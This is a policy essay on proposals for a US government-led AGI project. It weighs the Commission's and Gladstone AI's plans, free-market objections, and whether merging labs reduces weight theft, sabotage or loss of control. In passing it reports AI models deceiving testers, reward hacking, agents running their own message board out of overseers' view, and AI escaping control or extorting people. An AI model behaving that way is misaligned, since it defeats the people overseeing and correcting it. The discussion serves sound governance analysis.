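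The two steps would give the companies long contracts and priority access to scarce equipment without putting the government in charge of a lab. Neither step would require the companies to merge, classify their research or accept a government veto over a training run, so the proposal is closer to a very large subsidy than to Aschenbrenner's project.

The Commission also gave very little reasoning. Its 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending the race. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the report contains no evidence for this. It defines AGI as AI that is as good as humans or better, and then, in the same sentence, as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which are very different goals for a crash programme. The recommendations don't discuss how to keep such a system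 under control. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission stressed partnerships with private companies without giving specific investment strategies.

China might still have a secret AGI programme, since governments don't usually announce such things. But the Commission gives Aschenbrenner's idea official status without adding a new argument for it. Its proposal also suited the politics of the time. Axios (2025) described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI companies. That makes it much easier to propose paying the labs than commanding them.

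### Manhattan Project rhetoric and actual control

Officials use the Manhattan Project comparison even more loosely than the Commission did. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". His department then identified 16 of its sites where companies might build data centres. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to combine the department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. In his order he likened its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The labs could rent land and supply models under these schemes, but they kept control of their weights and research plans.

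The original Manhattan Project was very different. From 1942 the US Army ran it under General Leslie Groves, who decided what to build, where to build it and how much each worker could know. It relied heavily on private firms. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, but it couldn't have sold plutonium to another customer or stopped work because a rival product looked more profitable.

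A useful test for any proposed "Manhattan Project for AI" is who decides whether the next training run goes ahead and who may see the results. If the company decides both, the name is mostly marketing. The name may still have effects, because Chinese officials might take it literally and start their own programme in response.

### How Gladstone AI would run a project

The most detailed plan comes from Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone AI. The State Department hired Gladstone, then a four-person firm, in 2022 to report on the dangers of AI, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. For their next investigation, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the brothers spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces veterans, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and executives, constitutional lawyers and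 data centre builders. They also took former special forces operators to inspect a working AI data centre.

Harris and Harris are less committed to a national project than their title suggests. They ask what one would need to succeed, and say that many of their security measures are worth taking even if nobody starts one. But they have no doubt that under the present arrangement the United States has no lead to protect, because China can take whatever it wants from the labs.

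They would probably put the Department of Energy in overall charge, a view they reached after talking to officials from dozens of departments and agencies. The department knows how to run supercomputers, protect dangerous material and stop it from spreading, although it has limited experience with the kind of computers that train modern AI. But most of the specialists they asked, including some inside government, thought the government would be bad at running the project from day to day because the field moves too fast for federal hiring and purchasing. So private companies would do the technical work, while officials would supervise and closely watch security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

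The money would also come mostly from private investors. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of what Congress approves in its annual spending bills, and a project would cost more than that every year. Harris and Harris would let investors earn a return on any model the project could sell securely, perhaps dividing the revenue according to each lab's market value when the labs merged. The government would pay for security, oversight and research into controlling AI, because investors have little reason to fund them.

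That would solve the funding problem but bring back some of the commercial pressure that Aschenbrenner wanted to escape. Investors would earn money only when the project released something, so they would benefit financially if officials judged a model safe to sell. Harris and Harris themselves see a risk that the largest labs would shape the rules in their own favour.

Their plan also differs from the Manhattan Project in that it doesn't rely on secrecy, because everyone they consulted agreed that a data centre of the necessary size would use too much power to hide. China would know about the project from the beginning, and would probably speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. Harris and Harris therefore want new data centres far from cities, with components from trusted suppliers. They argue that protection against theft requires protection against sabotage too, because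 a project that lost its best data centre during a race would have to move its work somewhere less secure.

### What the claims about spying rest on

The Gladstone report's boldest claim is that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Harris and Harris cite published material for some of their claims, but many of the most striking ones come from unnamed sources.

| Claim | Basis |
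|---|---|
| China has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs | The assessment of an unnamed former defence official with counterintelligence experience |
| OpenAI left two flaws unfixed for months that together allowed theft of its weights | An unnamed former OpenAI researcher, who didn't know whether the company had since fixed them |
| A cheap attack could close a $2 billion data centre for six months or more | An unnamed special forces operator and the centre's unnamed security chief |
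| Well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad | An unnamed senior researcher at one lab |
| The chance of losing control of superintelligence is typically 10% to 80% | Conversations with 12 unnamed current or former lab researchers |
| A former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms | A US Justice Department court document |

Anonymity is no reason to dismiss these people, since a counterintelligence officer can't publish the evidence and a lab employee who talks about security may lose a job. Several of the claims also fit RAND's findings on how hard it is to stop a determined state. But outsiders can't check whether the former defence official had seen evidence of intrusions at every lab or was inferring them from China's known skill and the labs' known weaknesses. An inference would still be worth hearing, but it would be a much weaker basis for saying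 "almost certainly".

Harris and Harris go further and advise readers to assume that China knows every algorithmic secret the labs have. Chinese models still trail the best American ones, but a shortage of chips could explain that, so the gap doesn't refute the claim. It does suggest that stolen secrets are less useful without the computing power to apply them.

They also treat a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan as a possible first move towards a national superintelligence project. Adjusting for lower prices in China, they value it at $275 billion, about twice the figure at market exchange rates. The state-owned Bank of China announced the sum as financing over five years for companies across the AI industry. That is a lot of money, but it looks more like industrial policy than a secret race to superintelligence.

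### Sabotage abroad and checks at home

Gladstone's most aggressive recommendation is for offensive operations to degrade and delay Chinese AI projects. These would be part of the work of a counterintelligence team that hunted for threats and acted against them from the project's first day, because intelligence veterans told Harris and Harris in interviews that defence alone would fail. The project would first slow China down, then secure American research, and only then push on towards superintelligence, since faster progress in an insecure lab would help China as much as America. The published version blacks out much of the detail.

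Harris and Harris accept that a national project risks retaliation from China, but reply that any serious attempt at superintelligence will provoke China, whether a company or the government makes it. They also dismiss cooperation with China because no national security professional they spoke to took it seriously. That may reflect whom they asked, because people who have spent careers running operations against China and Russia are unlikely to be optimistic about treaties. They do want research into chips that could verify an agreement without either side having to trust the other, but they think such chips are years away.

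Some people who worry about Chinese power reject the reply about provocation. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, joined Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks in arguing against a Manhattan Project for AGI. They warned that China would act before America finished building a weapon that could dominate it, possibly by sabotaging the project. Schmidt and Wang had both spent years urging Washington to compete harder with China on AI, so they were disagreeing with people who saw much the same threat. Harris and Harris think the project should attack Chinese AI work before China can attack the project, while Schmidt and his colleagues think that starting the project makes a Chinese attack more likely.

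Gladstone's plan gives more attention to oversight than the Commission did. Harris and Harris worry that a political appointee in charge of superintelligence could become more powerful than any leader in history. They recommend requiring several leaders, each responsible for a different concern such as strategy, security or control of the AI, to approve major decisions like a dangerous training run. A full-time official with technical expertise would watch for signs that the AI was escaping control, report to the project's leadership and have some authority over development. The project would need to be able to stop if it discovered a serious security breach, the AI looked too difficult to control, or the oversight was failing.

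They also want the overseers to talk directly to researchers. Dozens of people at labs and in government had complained to them that company policy teams filter what officials hear. Researchers would therefore have a duty to report problems and legal protection for doing so. If a model became very good at persuasion, nobody would be allowed to use it alone, in case it persuaded its operator to do something they shouldn't.

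Some of these ideas are specific enough to put into a contract or a law. The hardest questions remain open, such as how many people must approve a decision, which decisions count as major, and how to remove a leader whom a foreign power or the AI itself has compromised. The plan's timing requirements also conflict, as Harris and Harris more or less admit. They say the checks must exist before the project needs them, but also that the country may have to break ground on a data centre within months. If time runs short, it will be easier to postpone agreeing on voting rules than to delay the delivery of chips.

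### Armies run on electricity too

Aschenbrenner thinks a government takeover of advanced AI is inevitable because the technology will be essential to military power. But electricity, steel, explosives and computers are also essential, and private companies still produce most of them. Governments usually leave the industrial base open and keep the last few steps secret, so a foreign spy may learn how power stations work without learning how to build a B-2 bomber.

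A frontier model could be like electricity in this respect, with thousands of businesses using it for ordinary things. The armed forces would combine it with secret data, special software and weapons, and would guard those additions as they already guard other military secrets. Under the contracts described earlier, they could classify their own version of a model and leave the commercial version unclassified. The government would then be an important customer and would not need to take over the industry.

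The hawks' best reply is that the expensive and difficult step, training, comes earlier in AI than its equivalent does in aircraft. Once a model is trained, a few good engineers can take just months to write the software that lets it act on its own. Someone who steals the weights of a model that can break into military networks therefore already has most of the weapon, unlike a thief with a power station's blueprints, who is still far from having a bomber.

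This is a good reason to guard the weights of such a model much more closely than a power station's blueprints. It doesn't follow that the government must choose the research or merge the companies. The claim that a national project is inevitable is even harder to defend, because the government could act too late. If several labs and countries reach similar capabilities within a few months of each other, seizing one lab will not give Washington control of the technology.

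### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, examined the comparison between AI and the bomb in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, in September 2026. She finds one parallel useful, and it supports the hawks. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which makes most Americans uncomfortable, and the head of an AI lab can likewise decide alone to release a model that might harm millions of people. But lab executives answer to investors, while the president has a mandate from voters and faces impeachment, removal under the 25th Amendment or a military that refuses an unlawful order.

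Aschenbrenner would agree with all of this. But Gibbons wants oversight and regulation that apply to every company, and time for the government to deal with the dangers. She suggests delaying the release of more capable models and strictly limiting AI that improves itself. She uses the nuclear comparison to argue for slowing down, whereas Aschenbrenner uses it to argue for building faster under better management.

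The comparison works less well for keeping the technology safe. American nuclear planners aim for what they call surety, which means that a weapon stays secure, never goes off by accident and can be used only on authorized orders. Warheads are kept under guard and cannot act by themselves, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to models that can. Gibbons points to the Hugging Face attack. Before it, OpenAI's agents had set up their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A national project could keep its models away from the public, which would remove the commercial half of this problem, but its researchers would still have to contain the models, and they would start with the same methods as the private labs.

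Both sides cite Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Aschenbrenner presents Szilard as the man who saw what was coming while officials wasted years. Gibbons recalls that Einstein later called signing the letter his greatest regret. The letter raised the possibility that Germany was working on a bomb, and that fear drove the American project. Near the end of the war, American investigators discovered that the German programme had never come close. The fear was reasonable, since nobody in 1939 could have known this, but the precedent is awkward for a commission that wants a race with China and offers no evidence that China has entered it.

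### The free-market objection

Many people who want America to beat China think state control is the surest way to lose. Adam Thierer makes a broad version of this argument in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He distinguishes "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies outright, from "soft" nationalization, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed that the public own half of each big AI company, and Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with labs including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking stakes or sharing profits.

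Thierer objects to all of this and says it tempts national security hawks, among others. He argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, and that markets find out by having many companies try different ones, with the failures losing money. He thinks officials who co-owned the industry would have to choose which firms to support and which methods to develop, and would choose worse than markets do. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

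Some of this doesn't apply to Aschenbrenner and Gladstone, whose proposals don't depend on the government owning shares. Private operation also partly answers the complaint about slow and clumsy officials, but not the one about discovery. If the leading labs merge, America has one research plan instead of several, however brilliant the private managers are. A mistake that would have set back one lab could then lose the country its lead. The hawks' best defence is that the labs already follow mostly similar methods, so a merger would lose less variety than Thierer fears and would let everyone share the same chips. The Manhattan Project kept some variety by paying for several ways of making bomb fuel at once, but it had nearly unlimited money and its leaders knew clearly what they were trying to make.

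David Sacks, whom President Trump chose as his AI adviser at the start of his second term, has also favoured competing with China while trusting private companies. He and two other officials signed *Winning the Race*, the administration's July 2025 AI plan, which relied heavily on removing regulations and building data centres faster. The following month he argued that predictions of a rapid leap to superintelligence had been wrong, because the leading companies kept overtaking one another and none had pulled away. He saw the companies' rivalry as protection against any single group gaining too much power.

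Sacks and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree first about how AI will develop, and then about what the government should do. If capabilities keep improving at a similar pace across several companies, merging them would end useful competition to prevent a danger that hasn't appeared. But if one lab's AI starts improving itself so quickly that nobody can catch up, the protection Sacks expects from competition disappears, and the government would have very little time to build the project Aschenbrenner wants it to start now.

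## Why some safety advocates welcome state control

A safety advocate could want the US government to take charge of the American labs even if they were certain that China will never build superintelligence. A lab can lose a dangerous model to a thief, or build an AI that nobody can stop, without China being involved.

Some of the clearest arguments for state control come from critics of an essay that opposes it. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tentatively concluded that merging the Western labs would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Readers on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, objected that Davidson and Hadshar had underrated the dangers of having several labs, and the two replied to these objections.

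### Stolen copies and the weakest lab

A stolen model runs without its maker's filters or monitoring, and the maker can't withdraw it. If a lab discovered that its newest model had been deceiving its testers and shut it down, a stolen copy would keep running, and whoever held it may not know or care about the problem.

So far this argument supports only better security. It also supports merging the labs if the government cannot guard several as well as it could guard one. One LessWrong commenter argued that the least careful lab determines the security of them all, and that more labs mean more people who might leak information or spy.

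Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who was giving his personal opinion, illustrated the idea with numbers. If a thief has a 50% chance of breaking into a single merged project, and the same chance at each of three separate labs, the chance of breaking into at least one lab is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Scher accepted that the thief might have to divide the effort among the labs, so he lowered the odds to 33% for each. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%, which is still higher than the 50% chance for the merged project.

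Scher said he had made the numbers up. The calculation also assumes that the labs' models are equally worth stealing, which he called a bad assumption. But he pointed out that people who want several labs to balance one another's power have to assume something similar, because a lab that is far behind can't balance the power of the others.

Hadshar replied that several labs don't need to be as secure as one merged project, as long as they are secure enough. She expected the government could bring two to five labs up to SL4, and perhaps SL5. She added that a merged project might be a larger target, since a government in a hurry could turn three labs of 100 people into a project of 1,000. Neither side had much evidence about what the government could secure. The weakest-link argument is strong against the present arrangement, in which each lab mostly chooses its own protections, but much less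 persuasive against a legal minimum, which forces the weakest lab to improve.

A company can also give its weights away. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, predict that if the government intervenes little, developers will probably publish highly capable models for anyone to download. They think this would greatly increase the risk of biological attacks. A single state project would be unlikely to publish its weights, although Congress could instead try to forbid private labs from publishing theirs.

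### The race among American companies

Aschenbrenner argues that a lab that pauses alone will fall behind its American rivals, and this holds even if China is out of the race. The cautious lab may lose customers and investors, and the public will soon be using a competitor's equally dangerous model anyway. If the labs merged, their teams would have the same employer, and none would lose business by waiting.

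This argument assumes that much of the haste comes from fear of other American companies, and that only a merger would remove it. Davidson and Hadshar doubted the second assumption because they thought regulation could curb the race and companies might also compete to be safer. Scher replied that he had seen no such competition in the previous year. Labs had shared little safety research that competitors could use in their products, and he thought their published safety policies were weak.

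Davidson expected customers to reward safety eventually. He argued that an AI that secretly works against its user harms the customer, whereas buying from a company with good environmental credentials mostly benefits other people. Some evidence against this soon appeared. In 2025 a participant in the discussion pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the participant, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson accepted the point, but doubted that a typical government-led project would do much better. He had also become more worried about racing. He now thought two projects were probably better than six, but still probably better than one.

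Competition also leaves each company free to decide how often to check for danger. Hastings-Woodhouse compared their policies in 2025 using "effective compute", computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. OpenAI's policy called for new tests after every doubling, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. A merged project would have a single rule, but a law regulating the whole industry would also provide one.

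### Fewer chances of a catastrophic mistake

Scher thought the essay had missed a more important argument, which applies even if the companies aren't racing. He compared building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their makers didn't intend. More developers make more draws, so it becomes more likely that one of them builds a misaligned AI.

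Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes control. With five developers, the chance that at least one builds one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single developer.

The conclusion depends on whether one bad AI does more harm than a good one can prevent. Scher thinks it does, because destroying people is easier than protecting them. Humans die easily, a hostile AI might seize power by extorting a few of them, and engineered diseases seem to give the attacker an advantage. A safe AI that arrives three months before a dangerous one might therefore not help much.

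Davidson replied that one good lab might instead save the others. It could find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce such clear evidence of danger that everyone changed course. He compared five labs, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a 40% chance of solving it. The single project's odds are the same in either scenario, but the five labs fail if one bad AI is enough to cause catastrophe and succeed if one good lab is enough to save everyone.

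The two men's views were closer than this suggests. Davidson thought the good lab would matter more with the AI capabilities of the time and the next few years, but he accepted that this could easily reverse once AI became superhuman and could design world-ending weapons. That would be a reason to prepare for a merger but not to carry it out yet.

The assumption that the labs' risks are independent is also doubtful, because frontier labs hire from the same pool of researchers and use many of the same methods. If a flaw in a shared method makes an AI uncontrollable, all five labs could fail for the same reason, and merging them would barely change the odds. A merged project would also take a new risk with each more capable model it trained, so merging would reduce the number of risks only if someone decided to train fewer of these models.

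Scher does want somebody to make that decision. He would have researchers inspect each AI carefully, use the safe ones to improve alignment, and wait until they were confident before building another. He thought that regulation strict enough to impose this on private companies would amount to centralization. Davidson used the word only when a single project does the main training. Five private labs that need a government licence for each large training run are not centralized by Davidson's definition, but they could still meet most of Scher's demands.

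### Would a single project actually pause?

A single authority could stop work at every American lab with one order. Hadshar agreed that stopping one project could be a lot easier than stopping many. But this would help only if the person in charge found out about the danger in time and was willing to give the order.

Private companies have a financial reason to avoid a long pause because, as Scher has pointed out, they raise money on the promise of large future profits. He wanted Anthropic to develop income that didn't depend on ever more capable models, and to plan for what would happen to employees whose shares lost value during a pause. A project funded by Congress wouldn't have this problem, though the plan by Harris and Harris would keep some of it because it relies mostly on private investors.

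A government project could instead keep going because of competition with China. Hadshar thought the government was much more likely to merge the labs to beat China than to make AI safe. The director of such a project would have told Congress that the country was in danger unless America finished first, and would find it awkward to return a year later and ask for a six-month pause. Harris and Harris want strong oversight but also want to balance it with "an imperative for speed".

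The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb effort, and he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. But governments have sometimes stopped dangerous work. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all suspended nuclear tests in late 1958, and the suspension lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. They kept making weapons during the suspension, and each could see that the others had stopped testing. An American AI project might likewise pause more readily if China did the same, so the safety case has to take some account of China.

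Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development. But if it does, she wants the project's leaders to be willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly. They would also track how hard alignment proves to be. One bad sign would be persistent trouble with "reward hacking", in which an AI finds ways to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. A good sign would be fixes that keep working as models grow. Leaders who agree in advance on what would make them stop will find it harder to explain away a warning later.

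If Congress passed something like the Frontier Act, regulators could order a pause without merging the companies, and an order to three companies needn't be much harder to write than an order to one. Regulators would still depend on companies for much of their information, and Davidson and Hadshar conceded that good regulation is difficult in such a young field. But officials whose careers don't depend on finishing the model may be more willing to halt its development.

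Some people think a merger would slow AI down even if nobody ordered a pause. John Wentworth made this point in the comments on Davidson and Hadshar's *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, and considered it the most important point missing from the essay. Commenters discussed nuclear fusion, where many small projects in the 1960s gave way to a few large ones and progress became very slow. Another reader thought the difficulty of fusion explained both the large projects and the slow progress. Xavier O'Rourke, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay, argued that a badly run organization might achieve less than a good one with a tenth of its budget. Hadshar tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow progress than to speed it up, but said she could change her mind if it brought together far more computing power.

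A slower project would give researchers more time to make AI safe. But bureaucracy would probably slow safety research too, and if the merger brought together enough chips to make up for the bureaucratic delays, the project would reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

### Losing the other labs' discoveries

When five labs study the same danger, one may notice what the others missed. Each lab also has a commercial reason to publish evidence that a competitor's method is unsafe. Merging the labs would remove that reason and might leave researchers who doubted the chosen method working for the person who chose it.

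Davidson was especially worried about losing experiments that could show whether ordinary training produces AIs that secretly seek power. He thought such evidence would become meaningfully less likely if the government closed all but one of the top five labs, chosen at random. Scher estimated a 30% chance that such evidence would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, and a 75% chance that a solution to alignment would do so if a lab shared it with everyone. But he doubted that companies would give such a valuable secret to their competitors. They wouldn't be competitors in a merged project, so merging would still have this advantage even if Davidson is right.

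Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a single project have a separate team for each line of safety research, because nobody knows which will work. But the teams would all answer to the same leaders, and if those leaders misjudged a model, no other American lab would have an equally powerful one to test against it. Hadshar worried more about a misaligned AI with no equals than about one among other powerful AIs that were working properly.

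### What the supporters ask for

Safety researchers who see advantages in a single project don't necessarily want the US government to start one. Barnett and Scher are an example, even though Scher argued forcefully for fewer developers. In their 2025 report, they compare four paths for AI and rate the risks of each.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
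| International halt, with the means to enforce it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private labs with little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, so they can't settle the argument, but they show which parts of the safety case for state control the two accept. Barnett and Scher think a national project would do much better than private labs at keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. They rate it no better on loss of control, because the project they have in mind would still race to build superintelligence. They want governments to build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and to halt it until researchers can justify continuing. Governments would need a great deal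 of power to do this, but they wouldn't have to run a lab.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, presents a more favourable picture of a merger. In the version where humans keep control, a small oversight committee decides to slow the leading company's work. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to give the company most of its American competitors' computing power, which makes up for the lead it lost by slowing down. The company also brings in outside safety researchers. The authors say they don't recommend this course, and their story depends on the committee making a good decision under great pressure.

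Others have considered an international project. In 2025 Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that designers of such a project look at Intelsat, the organization through which the United States and its partners built a shared satellite communications system from 1964. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that members of a global project might pass everything they learned to secret projects at home and work harder on those.

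### The beliefs behind the position

People who expect superintelligence within a few years have the most reason to consider having the government merge the labs, because there may be no time to build a competent regulator or negotiate a treaty. Someone who expects superintelligence to take 20 years can try regulation first. Those who favor a merger also have to believe that the government could combine several companies within a few years without disrupting their safety work.

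The probability of losing control matters even more. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. The merger would lower the risk of losing control by only one point for someone who puts it at 5%, but by ten points for someone who puts it at 50%. These numbers are invented, but two people who agree about what a merger would do could still disagree about whether to have one, because they start with different estimates of the risk of losing control.

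Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and admitted that they hadn't modelled the trade-off. One commenter replied that their conclusion depended entirely on this low estimate, since a human dictator is a danger only if humans remain in control of the AI. He would rather have almost any group of people in charge than lose control to a machine. Hadshar answered that a merger might not be a good idea even on a much higher estimate of the risk, because it could make the race with China worse. She added that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

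Supporters of state control also tend to distrust lab executives. A chief executive who has promised investors rapid growth may not be the best person to decide how urgent an alarming test result is. But this distrust supports a government project only if officials would do better. Another LessWrong commenter abandoned a draft of a similar essay about a single project because he expected President Trump to put someone in charge who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them.

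## Would state control make theft of the weights less likely?

Hawks and safety advocates who want a national project expect the government to guard model weights better than companies do. They are partly right, because the government has powers that no company can buy. But it could use most of those powers to protect several separate labs, and it has lost some of its most valuable secrets to people it had vetted.

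### What the government can do that a lab can't

Labs can hire a lot of expertise. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how labs recruit former intelligence staff, reportedly including people from the CIA. A former CIA officer knows how foreign services approach their targets, but no longer has the agency's sources or legal powers.

Those powers matter most in counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. With a warrant, the FBI can tap a suspected employee's phone. It can also follow the foreign intelligence officer who meets him, and leave the employee in place to learn who else is involved. A lab can read its own computer logs, suspend the employee and call the police.

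A recent case at OpenAI shows how company security and law enforcement can work together. In September 2026, a routine check found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a conference room television. The authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with planting it to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to the Associated Press's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* reported that prosecutors say he had more than 160 hours of recordings, including a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. Prosecutors have said they have no evidence that he acted for a foreign government, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley*.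 Finding the recorder required no special powers, but searching the engineer's laptop required a criminal investigation, which took place while OpenAI remained a private company.

The government can also vet people more thoroughly. An applicant who lies on a security clearance form commits a federal crime, and investigators can check the answers against criminal, financial and intelligence records. Private employers can see much less, and American law forbids most of them to use lie detectors. A lab that turned away everyone born in China would also risk a discrimination suit.

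Intelligence agencies that have read an attacker's messages may know what is coming, and can share the details with a lab's cleared staff.

The remaining advantage of state control is physical defence. A company can build fences and hire guards but, unlike the government, can't legally jam or shoot down a drone over its data centre. The government also already protects nuclear sites with its own armed forces. These protections help more against sabotage than theft, because a stolen password is usually more useful than a drone for stealing weights.

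These powers help only if the government uses them. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) cites a December 2026 New York Times report that foreign spies were targeting AI companies more often, and that the Trump administration had disbanded a Justice and Commerce Department strike force against technology theft. The strike force had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024. The White House replied that counterintelligence arrests rose 42% in 2025, according to Key4biz. More arrests could mean better policing or more spies, so the figure doesn't show whether the labs are safer.

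Three competing labs could each have all of these protections, so merging them would improve security only if one project is easier to defend than three.

### Fewer systems to defend, and a bigger prize

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Davidson and Hadshar think a merged project would be more secure than separate labs if nothing else changed. Three labs have three security systems that could fail and perhaps three sets of models to protect. Merging them would reduce the attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker might get in. The merged project would also have more money for security than any of the separate labs, and closer access to the government's best protection.

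But a very large merged project could have more openings than the three labs did, because some of the attack surface depends on how many people and buildings a project has. It would also be a more valuable target, which could attract stronger attackers. And the attacks might start earlier, before the project had finished installing its defences. Davidson and Hadshar concluded that merging would make the weights harder to steal but give thieves more reason to try, and that it wasn't clear which effect would be larger.

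They thought the answer depended on the thief. A criminal gang that can't get past the stronger defences will fail however much it wants the weights. China has far more skill and money, and a national project would give it an especially strong motive. Merging the labs is therefore more likely to keep the weights from criminals and terrorists than from China. This is a problem for hawks, who want a merger mainly because of China.

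The risk of theft also depends on the number of copies. A lab that serves customers from many data centres has to protect the weights in all of them, while a secret project might keep the weights in one. But if the project supplied its model to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and allied governments, it could have as many copies as a commercial lab.

### When one project is safer than three

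Scher's calculation for three labs also gives the level of risk that a merged project would have to stay below. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each lab has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen over some period. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A merged project would be safer only if its own risk were below 27.1%, so it could be much easier to steal from than any single lab and still be an improvement.

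The labs' risks are also unlikely to be fully independent, because the labs buy similar chips and software. A hacker who found a flaw in a product that all three used might be able to steal weights from all of them. If half of each lab's 10% risk came from a shared weakness of this kind, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 19.2%. If all of it did, any theft would affect all three labs, and the chance would be 10%. In that case, a merged project would reduce the risk of theft only if it were safer than a single lab.

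The comparison also depends on how strong the attackers are. Suppose each of the three labs faces one serious attempt with a 10% chance of success. The merged project's better defences halve that chance to 5% per attempt, but it attracts more attempts. The last column of the table shows how many independent attempts it could face before it became less safe than the three labs.

| How the separate labs' risks are related | Chance that at least one lab is robbed | Attempts the merged project can face and still be safer |
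|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 27.1% | 6 (26.5% chance of theft) |
| Half of each lab's risk comes from a shared weakness | 19.2% | 4 (18.5%) |
| All of the risk comes from a shared weakness | 10.0% | 2 (9.8%) |

China could staff more attempts. One European intelligence agency estimates that the Chinese state has about 600,000 people working on intelligence and security, according to Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*. Many of them presumably focus on China's own population, but even a small fraction would be a large force to assign to a single project.

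The table also treats every theft as equally bad. But a thief who robbed the merged project could get the best of everything the three labs knew, rather than just one lab's weights and perhaps some of its algorithmic secrets. This matters less if the labs' models are about equally good, because one set of weights would then give the thief most of what they wanted.

### A visible project and the threat of sabotage

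If China couldn't steal from an American project, it might try to wreck it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) pictures a guarded compound in the American desert, full of the country's AI chips and top researchers and easily visible to satellites. The paper warns that China would act first, for fear that the Americans might either lose control of a superintelligence or use it to dominate everyone else.

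A rival state could sabotage an AI project in several ways. An insider could corrupt the training data so that the finished model performed badly and nobody knew why. Hackers could damage the cooling equipment or a nearby power station. Missile strikes are also possible, though Hendrycks and colleagues consider them probably unnecessary. Putting the data centre deep underground would protect it from missiles, but not from hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

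Better protection against theft might even make sabotage more attractive. A China that can copy American models benefits when American research goes well. Take away the copies and it loses that benefit. (It could also do both. National security professionals described to Harris and Harris a scenario in which China waits until a lab is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, and then sabotages the lab while Chinese companies finish the work.)

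Some of this reasoning also applies to private labs. Their data centres are just as visible from space, and a private company on the verge of superintelligence would also frighten China. But with a national project, the US government would be openly declaring that it meant to win, which would make it harder for Beijing to treat the data centre as an ordinary business.

A merger would also make sabotage easier. A thief needs to succeed against only one of three labs, but someone who wants to stop American AI has to disable all of them. If a saboteur had an independent 10% chance of disabling each lab, the chance of disabling all three would be 0.1%, compared with 10% for a single project with the same defences. So a merger can reduce the risk of theft while increasing the risk of sabotage, at least if the project puts most of its work on one site.

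Making it impossible for China to steal the weights, as some people want, could also remove the threat of sabotage, which some hope will keep countries from racing. Barnett and Scher point out that for this threat to work, security must be strong enough to keep the weights from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see one another's progress and interfere with it. A project that reached SL5, the top of RAND's scale, might be too secure for that.

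### How well the government has kept its own secrets

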